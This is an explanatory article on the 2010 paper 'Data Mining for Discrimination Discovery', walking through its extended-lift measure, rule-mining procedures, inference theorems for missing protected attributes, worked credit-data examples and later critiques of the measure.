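# "Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery" (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010)

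## What problem did the article set out to solve?

*Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, by Salvatore Ruggieri, Dino Pedreschi and Franco Turini, is about searching records of past decisions for signs that a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, fared worse than other people. The decisions may concern loans, jobs or insurance, and either people or software may have made them. All three researchers worked at the University of Pisa in Italy. The article appeared in May 2010 in *ACM Transactions on Knowledge Discovery from Data*. It extends "Discrimination-aware data mining", a paper they presented in 2008 at KDD, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on data mining.

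Data mining is the automatic search of large collections of records for patterns. By 2010 lenders and insurers were using it to build classifiers, programs that learn from past cases how to sort new ones into classes such as good and bad credit risks. Many people saw data mining as a threat to fair treatment, and Ruggieri and colleagues agreed that it could be. They give the example of employers who habitually keep pregnant women out of certain jobs. A classifier that learns from those employers' records will probably find a strong link between pregnancy and rejection. It may then apply that link as a general rule, possibly without anyone noticing, because the rule is hidden inside the program. Ruggieri and colleagues proposed using the same kind of search to help auditors find such links.

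### The task

Economists had studied discrimination since the 1950s, and statisticians had methods for testing a suspicion that somebody already held, for example that a bank turns down too many women. According to the authors, analysts had no comparable help in finding the suspicious cases in the first place. The article therefore states the problem as one of search. The analyst supplies

- a dataset of historical decision records
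- a set of groups that may have suffered discrimination
- a criterion of unlawful discrimination.

The task is to find every pair of context and group for which the criterion holds within that context. A context is a subset of the records, such as all applications for a car loan or all applicants with no known savings.

The dataset is a table with one row for each decision. Each row holds a value for every attribute, such as age, savings or purpose of the loan, and an outcome, called the class. The main example is a public dataset on 1,000 German bank account holders, with 20 attributes and a credit rating of good or bad.

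The analyst lists the protected groups in terms of attribute values. A single value, such as "sex = female", is an item, and a combination of items is an itemset. Itemsets that mark a protected group are called potentially discriminatory (PD) itemsets. The definition uses combinations rather than single attributes because people may suffer for a mixture of traits that would cause them no trouble separately, such as being a pregnant woman seeking work, or belonging to a minority and living in a poor district. If two itemsets are on the list, their combination must be on it too, so an analyst who lists women and older people has also listed older women.

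Ruggieri and colleagues divide the protected group's rate of a given outcome by the rate for everyone in the context. They call this ratio extended lift, and the analyst sets a threshold, α, at which it counts as discriminatory. A potentially discriminatory (PD) itemset in a rule is thus only a reason to investigate. Most comparisons that involve a protected group may turn out to be harmless, and some may favour the group. Ruggieri and colleagues also expected internal auditors, regulators and consumer councils to use the method to check whether a policy of positive action has left a trace in the records.

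The search is hard for two reasons. The first is that discrimination could be hidden in any combination of attribute values. A bank's records as a whole may show no difference between men and women, even though older women find it extremely difficult to get a car loan. An analyst who compares only the overall rates will miss this, and so will one who examines car loans without separating applicants by age. With 20 attributes of four values each, and if any attribute can be left open, there are 5 to the power of 20 combinations, or about 95 trillion. Most match no record in a table of 1,000 rows, but 6.6 million combinations were each shared by at least 1% of the German records. A cut-off like this makes the search feasible, but it also means that "every" in the statement of the task excludes groups below the cut-off.

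The second difficulty is that the records may lack the relevant attribute. Lenders often do not record an applicant's race, and in some settings they are not allowed to. The data can still reflect the effects of race through attributes correlated with it, but an analyst needs outside information to recognise those effects.

### Rules, support and confidence

To search systematically, the authors needed a uniform way to write down regularities, and they used classification rules, which come from an established branch of data mining. A classification rule has the form X → C, where X is an itemset and C is an outcome. It means that records with the attribute values X have the outcome C. The rule need not be one that any loan officer ever followed. It describes a pattern in the data, which may hold for many or few of the records with those values.

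Two numbers describe how far it holds. Support is the share of all records that satisfy both sides of the rule. Confidence is the share of records with the outcome C among those that satisfy X. In symbols, if supp(X) is the share of records that contain X, then

conf(X → C) = supp(X, C) / supp(X).

The article introduces these ideas with an invented example from New York:

| Rule | Confidence |
|---|---|
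| city = NYC → class = bad | 25% |
| race = black, city = NYC → class = bad | 75% |

A quarter of all applicants from New York have a bad credit rating, compared with three quarters of the black applicants from there. Adding the item "race = black" to the condition therefore triples the rule's confidence.

Ruggieri and colleagues give only the percentages, but we can illustrate them with counts. Suppose the dataset has 10,000 records, 2,000 of them from New York, and 500 of those 2,000 have a bad rating. The first rule then has a confidence of 500/2,000, or 25%, and a support of 500/10,000, or 5%. If 200 of the New Yorkers are black and 150 of those have a bad rating, the second rule has a confidence of 150/200, or 75%, and a support of 150/10,000, or 1.5%. Analysts use confidence to compare groups and support to check how many people a rule is based on, since a rule with 100% confidence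 may be based on only three applicants.

In this example, New York is the context, and the first rule gives the rate for everyone there, including black applicants. The second rule is a PD rule because it names a protected group. A rule like the first, whose condition contains no PD itemset, is potentially non-discriminatory (PND).

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The article follows legal and social research in distinguishing direct from indirect discrimination. Rules or procedures discriminate directly when they explicitly impose a disproportionate burden on a minority or disadvantaged group. They discriminate indirectly when they impose the same burden without mentioning the group, whether or not anyone intends it.

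Redlining is the standard case of indirect discrimination. A lender refuses credit to people from a certain neighbourhood, most of whom belong to one ethnic minority. The policy mentions only an address, but it excludes much the same people as a policy that mentioned race. In the New York example, the records contain no information on race, but they show that 95% of applicants from postal code 10451 have a bad rating, against 25% in the city. This gap alone could have many explanations. The analyst then learns from census data that 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are black, and can infer that black residents there must also have had a very high rate of bad ratings. Ruggieri and colleagues call such outside facts background knowledge, and they call the strategy for combining them with the mined rules an inference model.

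For the purposes of the search, the two kinds of discrimination differ in what the data contain. If the records include the protected attribute, the analyst can mine PD rules from them and check each one; otherwise the analyst has to infer PD rules from neutral ones. This distinction is convenient, but a lawyer would sort the cases differently. A lender that never looked at race could still produce the 75% figure for black applicants by applying a neighbourhood rule, and an auditor who had added race to the records would find it by the direct route. A lender could also choose a postal code in order to keep black applicants out, and the mined rule would then name no protected group even though the discrimination was deliberate. Neither route reveals what the decision-maker knew or wanted, and Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini write that a PD rule is not necessarily evidence of discriminatory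 action.

### The legal setting

The authors draw on US federal statutes, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the Fair Housing Act (which also covers housing finance), the Equal Pay Act and the Pregnancy Discrimination Act. They also use the European Union's Racial Equality Directive and Employment Equality Directive, the British acts on sex discrimination and race relations, and two Australian state laws, from Victoria and Queensland.

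Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini mainly take from these texts the idea of a comparison. The European and British laws refer to treating people in a group "less favorably" than others. The Australian ones refer to a requirement that a higher proportion of people without the protected attribute can comply with. A court can read both as questions about proportions, and the confidence of a rule measures a proportion. The wording does not settle how large a gap has to be before it is unlawful, so the analyst chooses the threshold α. The authors modestly describe their contribution as a quantitative method in support of legal definitions that remain qualitative.

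In US law, the nearest counterpart to indirect discrimination is disparate impact, where a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group and no legitimate reason justifies it. In 2010, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, provided for such claims under the name "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now administers the regulation, removed the test in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Under this rule, neutral criteria break the law only if someone designs or applies them as intentional proxies for a protected characteristic. The change took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, and at least two lawsuits challenge it. Rouzer (2026) announced the later one on October 29 in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written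 for the National Consumer Law Center, one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015 but has not ruled on them under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

A redlining pattern in a lender's records can still lead an investigator to a deliberate proxy, but under the present Regulation B the unequal effect would not be a violation by itself. Even under the old test, the lender could have defended that effect with a legitimate business reason. The article's criterion has no separate step for this defence, so an analyst can only allow for a legitimate factor by including it in the context, for instance by comparing applicants with similar savings.

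### Discovery and prevention

Ruggieri and colleagues distinguish discovering discrimination from preventing it. Discovery means finding discriminatory decisions in a set of records. Prevention means building a classifier that does not make such decisions even though it learns from records that contain them. The article deals with discovery, and the authors state that it is the first to approach that problem with data mining. An analyst can also use discovery to check a finished classifier, by treating its outputs as decision records and searching them in the same way as a loan officer's.

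Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini point out that deleting race, sex and similar attributes from the training data guards only against direct discrimination. A classifier without access to race can still learn to reject people from one neighbourhood. They foresee that developers could instead modify the training data, the learning algorithm or the finished model, or combine these approaches. Work on the first and third had already begun. In 2009, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders had published a method that alters the training data in a controlled way, and the Pisa group had tried adjusting the confidence of a classifier's rules after training.

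The article goes beyond the 2008 paper partly by stating more clearly that the task is discovery. It also adds a second inference model, for what the authors call negated items. The first model, which already existed in 2008, cannot draw conclusions about women from records about men, because it needs some overlap between the neutral group and the protected one, and no record belongs to both. The new model covers this case, which the authors consider one of the most common in practice. The article also extends the formal language of rules to "not" and "or", so the theorems apply to a wider range of patterns.

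The article also adds an analysis of how each procedure's running time and memory use grow with the size of its input, and it reports running times on a desktop computer, most of them between a few seconds and several minutes. One procedure from 2008 now uses less memory. It previously had to hold all the neutral rules, of which there can be millions. Its memory use now depends on the amount of background knowledge, which the authors expect to be in the thousands of rules in real cases.

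Finally, the authors added a second dataset of 827 cases from a bank's loan records, which Petr Berka had prepared for a data mining competition in 1999. It fits the stated task less well than the German data because it records whether clients repaid their loans without problems, so, as the authors acknowledge, it contains no discriminatory decision to discover. They use it to look for groups that had trouble repaying, reasoning that a bank might be tempted to base a lending rule on such a pattern and so judge new applicants by the average of their group.

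## How does it find discrimination when the records name the protected group?

If a lender's records include sex, age or nationality, a program can directly compare outcomes for each protected group within each context. To do so, it must separate the part of a rule that describes the protected group from the part that describes the context.

### Separating the group from the context

The program identifies protected groups using the analyst's list of potentially discriminatory (PD) itemsets. The list can include combinations of attribute values, so the analyst can define a group narrowly. For example, an analyst concerned about ethnic minorities in poor districts can list that combination without treating everyone in a poor district as protected. A rule with only the district as a condition is then potentially non-discriminatory (PND), and the district can serve as a context.

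The list must include the combination of any two itemsets on it, so the program can split a rule's condition in only one way. It takes the largest PD itemset in the condition as the protected group, A, and the rest as the context, B. A condition cannot contain two different largest PD itemsets, because their combination would also be on the list and would be larger than either.

For the German credit data, Ruggieri and colleagues listed four items:

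- "female div/sep/mar", which they describe as women who are not single
- age above 52.6 years
- a job category for unemployed people and unskilled non-residents
- "foreign worker = yes".

Every combination of these items also counts as a group, which makes 15 in total. The labels in quotation marks come from the dataset, and later research found some of them to be wrong. The contexts come from the remaining attributes, which include the applicant's savings, property, housing, credit history and time in the current job, and the purpose and size of the loan. Numerical attributes such as age are split into bands, which explains the odd cut-off of 52.6 years. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini treat each good or bad rating as a decision to grant or deny credit.

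### Extended lift

Once the program has split a rule into group, context and outcome, it can measure how much difference the group makes. For a rule A,B → C,

extended lift = conf(A,B → C) / conf(B → C).

Ruggieri and colleagues use the name "base rule" for B → C, which gives the rate of the outcome for everyone in the context. An extended lift of 1 means the group received the outcome at this average rate, and a higher value means the group received it more often. Extended lift adapts lift, an older data mining measure that makes the same comparison over a whole dataset.

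A PD rule is α-discriminatory if its extended lift is at least the analyst's threshold, α, and α-protective if it is lower. The article illustrates this with two rules from the German data and a threshold of 3:

| Context | Group | Bad ratings in the context | Bad ratings in the group | Extended lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known savings | "Non-single women" | 17.8% | 27% | 1.52 |
| Loan for a used car | "Non-single women" over 52.6 | 16.5% | 100% | 6.06 |

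The savings rule is α-protective and the used-car rule is α-discriminatory. But the used-car rule has a support of 0.3%, or three people in a dataset of 1,000 records.

Extended lift can also be calculated as the group's share of the people who received the outcome divided by its share of everyone in the context. In the New York example with invented counts, 200 of the 2,000 applicants were black, or 10%, and they received 150 of the 500 bad ratings, or 30%. Dividing 30% by 10% gives 3, the same result as dividing black applicants' 75% rate of bad ratings by the overall rate of 25%. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini prove that the two calculations always agree. They use this to connect the measure with discrimination law, where a common argument is that a group is over-represented among people who were denied a benefit.

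### Outcomes with only two values

When a rating can only be good or bad, a small relative fall in one outcome may conceal a large relative rise in the other. Ruggieri and colleagues show this with people who wanted to buy a used car and had no checking account:

| Outcome | Everyone in the context | "Non-single women" | Extended lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 96.3% | 84.6% | 0.88 |
| Bad | 3.7% | 15.4% | 4.15 |

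These women had bad ratings at more than four times the average rate, but an analyst who looked only at good ratings would find that their rate was slightly below average.

The authors therefore define a strong version of the test. If an outcome has rate γ in the group and δ in the context, its extended lift is γ/δ. The extended lift of the opposite outcome is (1 − γ)/(1 − δ), so the program can calculate it without looking for another rule. A rule is strongly α-discriminatory if the larger of the two ratios is at least α. The larger ratio is always at least 1, so α must be at least 1 too.

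This version also finds cases that the minimum support would otherwise exclude. In the example, 11 of the 13 women had a good rating and two had a bad one. A search with a minimum support of 1%, or ten people, keeps the rule about good ratings and discards the one about bad ratings. The strong test recovers the ratio of 4.15 from the remaining rule. But that ratio is still based on only two women with bad ratings, and the analyst's minimum of ten no longer ensures that at least ten people received the unfavourable outcome.

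### The search

The search begins with frequent itemsets, which are combinations of values that occur in at least a chosen share of the records. The method can use the output of any existing program that finds these itemsets. Two further procedures then complete the search.

*ExtractCR* turns itemsets into rules. It goes through the frequent itemsets from the smallest to the largest and picks out those that contain an outcome. For each one, it

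1. separates the outcome C from the other items, X
2. looks up the support of X among the itemsets that are one item shorter
3. divides the support of the whole itemset by the support of X, which gives the confidence of X → C
4. removes the largest PD itemset from X and stores the rule as PD, or as PND if there was nothing to remove.

The procedure sorts rules by the number of items in their context, so that each PD rule and its base rule are in matching groups.

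*CheckAlphaPDCR* takes each PD rule, looks up its base rule among the PND rules, and divides the PD rule's confidence by the base rule's. It outputs the PD rule if the result is at least α. The strong version differs only in the ratio it calculates.

For the used-car rule, the starting itemset has four items: the age band, "female div/sep/mar", used car and bad rating. Its support is 0.3%, the same as for the three items without the rating, so the rule's confidence is 100%. The program removes the protected items, the age band and "female div/sep/mar", which leaves "used car" as the context. It then finds the base rule, which has a confidence of 16.5%, and calculates 100/16.5 = 6.06.

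The base rule is always available. Every record that matches a PD rule also matches its base rule, so if the PD rule is frequent enough to enter the search, the base rule is too. The program therefore checks every PD rule above the minimum support.

The authors ran both procedures on a desktop computer with a 2.4 GHz quad-core processor and 4 GB of memory:

| Minimum support | Frequent itemsets | PD rules | PND rules | Time to extract rules | Time to check them |
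|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 million | 1.45 million | 1.27 million | 38 s | 13.5 s |
| 0.5% | 26.8 million | 6.4 million | 5.3 million | 163 s | 55 s |
| 0.3% | 79.0 million | 20.0 million | 15.9 million | 519 s | 165 s |

Extracting and checking the rules took less than 12 minutes at the lowest support, not counting the initial search for frequent itemsets. The bigger difficulty is that 1,000 records produced 20 million PD rules. Many of these rules cover nearly the same people, because adding one more item to a context often excludes few of them. An analyst could read only a tiny fraction of the rules, so the result of an investigation depends greatly on how the analyst filters and ranks them.

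### What changes the results

Lowering the minimum support increases both the number of PD rules and the highest extended lift among them. Ruggieri and colleagues give three examples, all about people who had been in their jobs for between one and four years:

| Group | Rest of the context | People in the group with a bad rating | Bad ratings in the group | Extended lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Non-single women" | Skilled job, owns real estate | 11 | 48% | 2.39 |
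| Over 52.6 | Two existing credits | 5 | 100% | 3.60 |
| Over 52.6 | Savings of 1,000 or more | 2 | 100% | 9 |

The rule with the fewest people has the highest ratio. In that context 18 people had large savings, and the only two with a bad rating were also the only two older people. Sorting by extended lift alone tends to put cases like this at the top, and neither extended lift nor α accounts for chance. A companion paper, *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009), adds tests of statistical significance.

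An analyst can also set a minimum confidence for base rules, which limits extended lift. If at least 20% of everyone in a context has the outcome, the group's rate cannot be more than five times as high. The minimum does little to limit the strong version, because a context with a very high rate of good ratings has a very low rate of bad ones, and a group's rate of bad ratings can easily be several times that.

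Extended lift also depends on which outcome a rule predicts. With a minimum support of 1%, most of the high values came from rules about bad ratings, while rules about good ratings were more common among values below 1. The authors conclude that the groups on their list suffered discrimination more often than favourable treatment. But part of this pattern is arithmetic, because bad ratings are rarer in these data and a rarer outcome allows a higher ratio. In a context with 20% bad ratings, extended lift can reach 5 for bad ratings but only 1.25 for good ones, whichever group the analyst examines.

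A better check is to change the groups and keep the data the same. The authors did this with a second list containing "male single" and ages from 41.4 to 52.6. Rules about bad ratings became much less frequent and had lower extended lifts, while rules about good ratings became slightly more frequent and had slightly higher extended lifts. The authors took this as a sign that lenders favoured single men and people in their forties. The overall proportion of bad ratings was the same in both searches, so it cannot explain the difference.

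Some rules on the original list also favoured a protected group. One concerns people who had been in their jobs for less than a year, had no known property and had nobody to support their application. All five "non-single women" among them were rated good, which is 2.14 times the average rate. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini suggest that such a rule might reveal an affirmative action policy. With only five people, it could equally be a coincidence, and the records do not show why the lender gave those ratings.

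### Who should the group be compared with?

Extended lift compares a protected group with everyone in its context, including the group itself. If the group is large, its own treatment mostly determines the average, which limits how high extended lift can go.

Let q be the group's share of the context, p₁ its refusal rate and p₂ the refusal rate for everyone else. The overall refusal rate is

q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₂,

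which is at least q·p₁. Dividing p₁ by the overall rate therefore gives at most 1/q. The appendix to the 2010 article passes through this limit in a proof, on the way to a looser one that depends only on the minimum support.

Suppose that a group forms 80% of a context, and that a lender refuses 50% of its members and 5% of the other applicants. The overall refusal rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%, so extended lift is 50/41, or 1.22. The risk ratio, which compares the group with everyone else, is 50/5, or 10. If we keep the same refusal rates and vary only the size of the group, the risk ratio stays at 10 while extended lift changes a great deal:

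| Group's share of the context | Extended lift | Highest possible extended lift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.17 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.26 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.22 | 1.25 |

With the threshold of 3 used in the article's examples, a search could never flag a group that makes up more than a third of its context. If half of the applicants are women, their extended lift cannot exceed 2, even if the lender refuses every woman and no men. The strong version has the same limit, because the limit holds for both refusals and approvals.

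The risk ratio has a different weakness, which is that it can require dividing by zero. This happens in the rule about people with large savings, because nobody outside the older group had a bad rating. Extended lift gives 9, the highest possible value for two people in a context of 18.

In a later paper, *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery* (2012), Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini examined the choice of comparator. They reasoned that an analyst has time to check only the rules at the top of a list, so they tested whether different measures put the same rules there. They searched the German data again with a minimum support of 2%, or 20 people. The highest extended lift was 1.808, and the highest risk ratio was 9.515. Very few rules were in the top 1,000 by both measures.

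The rule with the highest risk ratio, 9.515, was missing from the extended lift list. The lowest extended lift on that list was 1.234, and a rule with that risk ratio can fall below 1.234 only if the group makes up about 79% or more of its context. The example of a group that forms 80% of a context is therefore close to a real case in the data. One rule in the top 1,000 by risk ratio had an extended lift of only 1.011, so an analyst using extended lift would have seen a group that fared almost the same as the average.

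Pedreschi and colleagues also compared measures that legal systems use. In their background section, they associate the risk ratio with the EU Court of Justice and the selection rate with US law, but their conclusion reverses the two. The selection rate divides the proportion of the protected group that received a benefit by the proportion of everyone else that did. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2024) supports the background section, since its "four-fifths rule" for employment compares the proportion of a group that is selected with that of the most successful group. In October 2026 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was close to withdrawing the guidelines that contain this rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

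These two measures overlapped least of all the pairs in the study. To see why, suppose one lender refuses 10% of a protected group and 1% of other applicants, and another refuses 90% and 60%. The risk ratio is 10 at the first lender and 1.5 at the second. But the protected group's approval rate is 91% of other applicants' at the first lender and only 25% at the second. An investigator would therefore start with the first lender if ranking cases by refusals, but with the second if ranking them by approvals.

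Extended lift does avoid one mistake that courts have made. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) points out that judges in EU cases often looked only at the composition of the disadvantaged group, which can misrepresent a disparity. In the 80% example, the protected group accounts for about 98% of refusals, partly because the group is so large. Extended lift corrects for this by dividing 98% by 80%, but the result understates how differently the lender treated the two groups.

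Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, tested several measures on artificial data with a known amount of discrimination. She gave 10,000 imaginary people random scores and assigned them to groups at random, then reassigned group membership in a chosen share of the records so that the highest scores went to the favoured group. Extended lift was steadier than two other ratios when the groups differed in size, but it could greatly exaggerate discrimination when nearly everyone received the same outcome. Žliobaitė advised against all of these ratios and preferred measures that subtract one rate from another. She tested how well each measure recovers the level of discrimination in a whole dataset, so her finding that extended lift was steadier does not help an analyst who has to rank thousands of contexts in which the group's share varies.

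Extended lift and the risk ratio both treat people in the same context as comparable. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, question this assumption for individual cases. They imagine a university that grants tenure based only on publication count. It rejects Clara, a mother with 12 papers, and Mike, who also has 12, but accepts Vincent, who has 18. If motherhood reduced how many papers Clara could write, Vincent may be the fairer comparator, because his record may be closer to what hers would have been. Álvarez and Ruggieri do not claim that either comparison is always right. But a search that uses "12 papers" as a context can only compare Clara with Mike, and it will find no difference between them.

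## How does it find discrimination when the protected attribute is missing?

If a lender's records leave out race, an analyst cannot calculate how often the lender refused black applicants. But the analyst can sometimes calculate a minimum refusal rate by combining the records with outside information, such as a census. Ruggieri and colleagues prove two theorems for this purpose. Theorem 6.2 uses a neutral trait that overlaps with the protected group, such as living in a certain neighbourhood. Theorem 7.2 uses the outcomes for the opposite group, such as men when the protected group is women.

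### The redlining calculation

The New York redlining example can be worked out by counting. Suppose there are 100 applicants from postal code 10451. In the records, 95 have a bad rating, and the estimate from the census is that 80 are black. Only five have a good rating, so even if all five are black, the other 75 black applicants must have a bad one. At least 75 of the 80 black applicants, or 93.75%, therefore have a bad rating, which is 3.75 times the city's rate of 25%.

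The census describes residents rather than loan applicants, but the difference matters little in this example. If only 60 of the applicants were black, at least 55 of them (91.7%) would have a bad rating.

The result compares black applicants from this neighbourhood with the whole city. It does not show that they fared worse than their neighbours, as we can see from the two extreme cases that fit the numbers:

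| | Black applicants with a bad rating | Other applicants with a bad rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible black applicants | 75 of 80 (93.75%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Most possible black applicants | 80 of 80 (100%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

In the first case, black applicants did slightly better than the others. The calculation shows that bad ratings were very common in the neighbourhood and that most of the people who received them were black. Redlining would produce this pattern, but so would poor credit histories among most of the neighbourhood's applicants.

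### The general bound

Theorem 6.2 turns this reasoning into a formula. It uses four quantities, all measured within a context B:

- γ, the rate of outcome C among people with a neutral trait D
- δ, the rate of outcome C among everyone in the context
- β₁, the share of the protected group A that has trait D
- β₂, the share of people with trait D who belong to group A.

The analyst gets γ and δ from the records, and β₁ and β₂ from background rules, which contain the outside knowledge. Minimum values are enough for β₁ and β₂. The theorem then gives a minimum for the protected group's rate:

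conf(A,B → C) ≥ (β₁/β₂)(β₂ + γ − 1).

Dividing this by δ gives a minimum for extended lift, the group's rate relative to the rate for everyone.

Among people with the trait, the smallest possible share who both belong to the group and have outcome C is β₂ + γ − 1, which is 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75 in the redlining example. Dividing by β₂ gives the minimum rate of outcome C among group members with the trait. Multiplying by β₁ then accounts for members without the trait. Their outcomes are unknown, so the bound must hold even if none of them had outcome C.

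In the redlining example β₁ is 1, because Ruggieri and colleagues define the protected group as black people in that neighbourhood. If the group were instead all black people in the city, and only 10% of them lived in the neighbourhood, the group's minimum rate would be 0.10 × 93.75%, or about 9.4%. This is 0.375 times the city's rate, so the group could be faring better or worse than average. About 27% of the city's black people would have to live in the neighbourhood for the minimum to reach the city's rate, and 80% for it to reach three times that rate.

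The theorem also gives a maximum, found by applying the same reasoning to the opposite outcome. The program uses the maximum for the strong version of the test, since a low maximum for good ratings implies a high minimum for bad ones.

### An example with a known answer

"Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery" illustrates the theorem with the German credit data by hiding the protected items, inferring a result and comparing it with the true one. The context was people with a "critical" credit history or credit elsewhere, low savings, no checking account and at least 2.8 years of residence. Of these people, 2.7% had a bad rating, compared with 16.7% of those aged up to 30.2.

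Suppose an analyst knows that 95% of these younger people are "non-single women", and that 70% of the "non-single women" in the context are in the younger group. The minimum rate of bad ratings for the women is

(0.70/0.95) × (0.95 + 0.167 − 1) = 8.6%,

or 3.19 times the average. The actual figure was 3.37, so the bound was close. Ruggieri and colleagues also calculated what happens if the outside information is less precise:

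| Minimum share of the women who are younger (β₁) | Minimum share of the younger people who are women (β₂) | Minimum ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 3.19 |
| 66.5% | 95% | 3.03 |
| 70% | 90% | 1.93 |

Lowering β₁ by a twentieth lowers the result by a twentieth. A similar change to β₂ has a much larger effect because it reduces the overlap from 0.117 to 0.067. If β₂ were about 87%, the minimum ratio would fall to 1 and the analyst could conclude nothing.

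The formula gives a positive minimum only if β₂ and γ add up to more than 100%. The redlining example meets this condition easily because 95% of the neighbourhood's applicants had bad ratings. With a rate of 16.7%, more than 83% of the people with the neutral trait must belong to the protected group. The method therefore needs either a very high rate of the outcome or a neutral trait that is almost a substitute for the protected one.

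### Inferring one group from its opposite

If the neutral trait is the opposite of the protected one, β₂ is zero and Theorem 6.2 does not apply. Theorem 7.2 covers this case for attributes with only two values. It relies on the fact that the overall rate is a weighted average of the two groups' rates:

δ = βp + (1 − β)γ.

Here β is the protected group's share of the context, p is its unknown rate and γ is the rate for the other group. Solving for the unknown rate gives

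p = (δ − (1 − β)γ) / β.

The article's example concerns single men who had been in their jobs for between one and four years, rented their homes and wanted to buy a new car. In this group, 90% had a good rating, as did 100% of those recorded as not being foreign workers. If foreign workers made up exactly half of the group, the share of them with a good rating must have been (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 80%. The other 20% had bad ratings, which is twice the group's average of 10%. The actual rate of bad ratings among foreign workers in the data is also 20%.

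"Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery" then considers an analyst who knows only that the share of foreign workers, β, is between 49.5% and 50.5%. The theorem gives a maximum of 83.8% for good ratings, so bad ratings were at least 1.62 times the average. This is a large drop from 2.0 for such a small uncertainty. Most of it is avoidable, because the theorem uses 49.5% for β in one place and 50.5% in another, although the true share cannot be both. Using 50.5% in both places gives a maximum of 80.2% and a minimum ratio of 1.98.

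The theorem is more useful when a lender or regulator has published only rates, such as those for men and for all applicants, than when the analyst has complete individual records. If complete records identify everyone who is not a foreign worker, the rest must be foreign workers, and the analyst can count their ratings directly without the theorem.

### The search

The procedure *CheckAlphaPNDCR* applies Theorem 6.2 to a whole dataset. It starts with a potentially non-discriminatory (PND) rule, X → C, and looks for background rules that link X to a protected group. It then tries the different ways of dividing X into a neutral trait, D, and a context, B. If X has five conditions, there are up to 32 divisions. For each one, the procedure calculates the minimum ratio and outputs the inferred potentially discriminatory (PD) rule if that ratio is at least α.

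Two checks save time. The program first tests whether β₂ and γ are large enough to give a positive minimum, which it can do before choosing a context. It then tests whether the result could reach α even if β₁ were 1, the most favourable value. This condition is

β₂(1 − αδ) ≥ 1 − γ.

With the figures from the example about younger people and an α of 3, β₂ must be at least 90.6%. The program applies equivalent checks to the opposite outcome, and drops a context only if it fails for both outcomes. It goes through the background rules in descending order of β₂, so a context that fails for one rule also fails for later rules.

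Ruggieri and colleagues tested the procedure on 1.27 million PND rules and 2.1 million background rules. The checks cut the running time from 434 seconds to 136 seconds at an α of 2.0 and to 158 seconds at 1.4. According to the complexity analysis in the appendix, the worst-case time doubles with each condition added to the longest background rule. Ruggieri and colleagues expect real background rules to have no more than about four to six conditions.

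The procedure for Theorem 7.2, *CheckAlphaPNDNegated*, requires less work. It removes an item such as "foreign worker = no" from a rule to obtain the context, looks up the overall rate and the protected group's share, and solves the equation. It took 9.6 seconds on the same rules.

### How much could it infer?

"Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery" generates the many background rules its tests need from the German data with the protected items restored. This is a best case, because every β₁ and β₂ is exactly right for the 1,000 people in the records. A real census would describe a different set of people, usually in broader categories, and would supply far fewer rules.

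With a minimum support of 0.3%, or three people, the program used Theorem 6.2 to infer 390 PD rules that were strongly 4-discriminatory. But with background rules limited to three conditions, the best result was two rules with a ratio of 2.45. A background rule with three conditions is already quite a detailed statistic, such as the share of women among people of a certain age and occupation in a certain district. The example with a ratio of 3.19 needs a background rule with five conditions, four for the context and one for age. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini conclude that only very detailed background knowledge can reveal highly discriminatory contexts.

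The article calls the number of inferred rules "absolute recall". In data mining, recall normally means the proportion of relevant cases that a method finds, but absolute recall is a count, so it does not measure what share of the strongly 4-discriminatory rules in the data the program recovered.

The test of Theorem 7.2 was narrower because "foreign worker" was the only listed protected attribute with two values. Theorem 7.2 gave higher ratios than Theorem 6.2 at a minimum support of 1%, but Theorem 6.2 gave stronger results at lower minimum supports.

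### The loan repayment data

The second dataset in "Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery" consists of 827 loan records from the PKDD 1999 Discovery Challenge. Its 15 attributes describe a bank's clients, their accounts and loans, and the districts where they lived. The outcome is repayment, so the rules do not describe the bank's decisions. The protected groups are women and people over 56.5 years old.

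With sex and age included, a direct search at a minimum support of 0.3% found rules showing large differences in repayment problems. Among clients in high-crime districts who had a loan of 30 to 42 months and no credit card, half of the older people had problems, 6.17 times the average for that group. In districts with a certain average salary and proportion of entrepreneurs, 43% of older women had problems, 3.47 times the average there. Each rule involves only about three clients with problems.

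Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini then removed the protected items and looked for a proxy. They chose a context of clients with loans of 31 to 42 months in districts with the highest crime and unemployment. In this context 6% of clients had problems, but the rate was 25% in districts with no more than two cities. A bank might therefore be tempted to refuse applicants from such districts. It could see from its own records that all the clients in the context who lived there were over 56.5, and that 80% of those over 56.5 in the context lived there.

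Ruggieri and colleagues state that by Theorem 6.2 the inferred rule about older people is strongly 4.2-discriminatory. However, the figures they print give a lower result. With β₁ = 0.8, β₂ = 1 and a problem rate of 25%, the minimum rate for older people is

(0.8/1) × (1 + 0.25 − 1) = 20%.

Dividing by the average of 6% gives about 3.3. The published article and the preprint both give 4.2, which is the ratio for everyone in the small-city districts (25% divided by 6%). Rounding cannot explain the difference. The true ratio for older people could still be 4.2, but only if those who lived elsewhere also had problems about 25% of the time, and the theorem provides no evidence of that.

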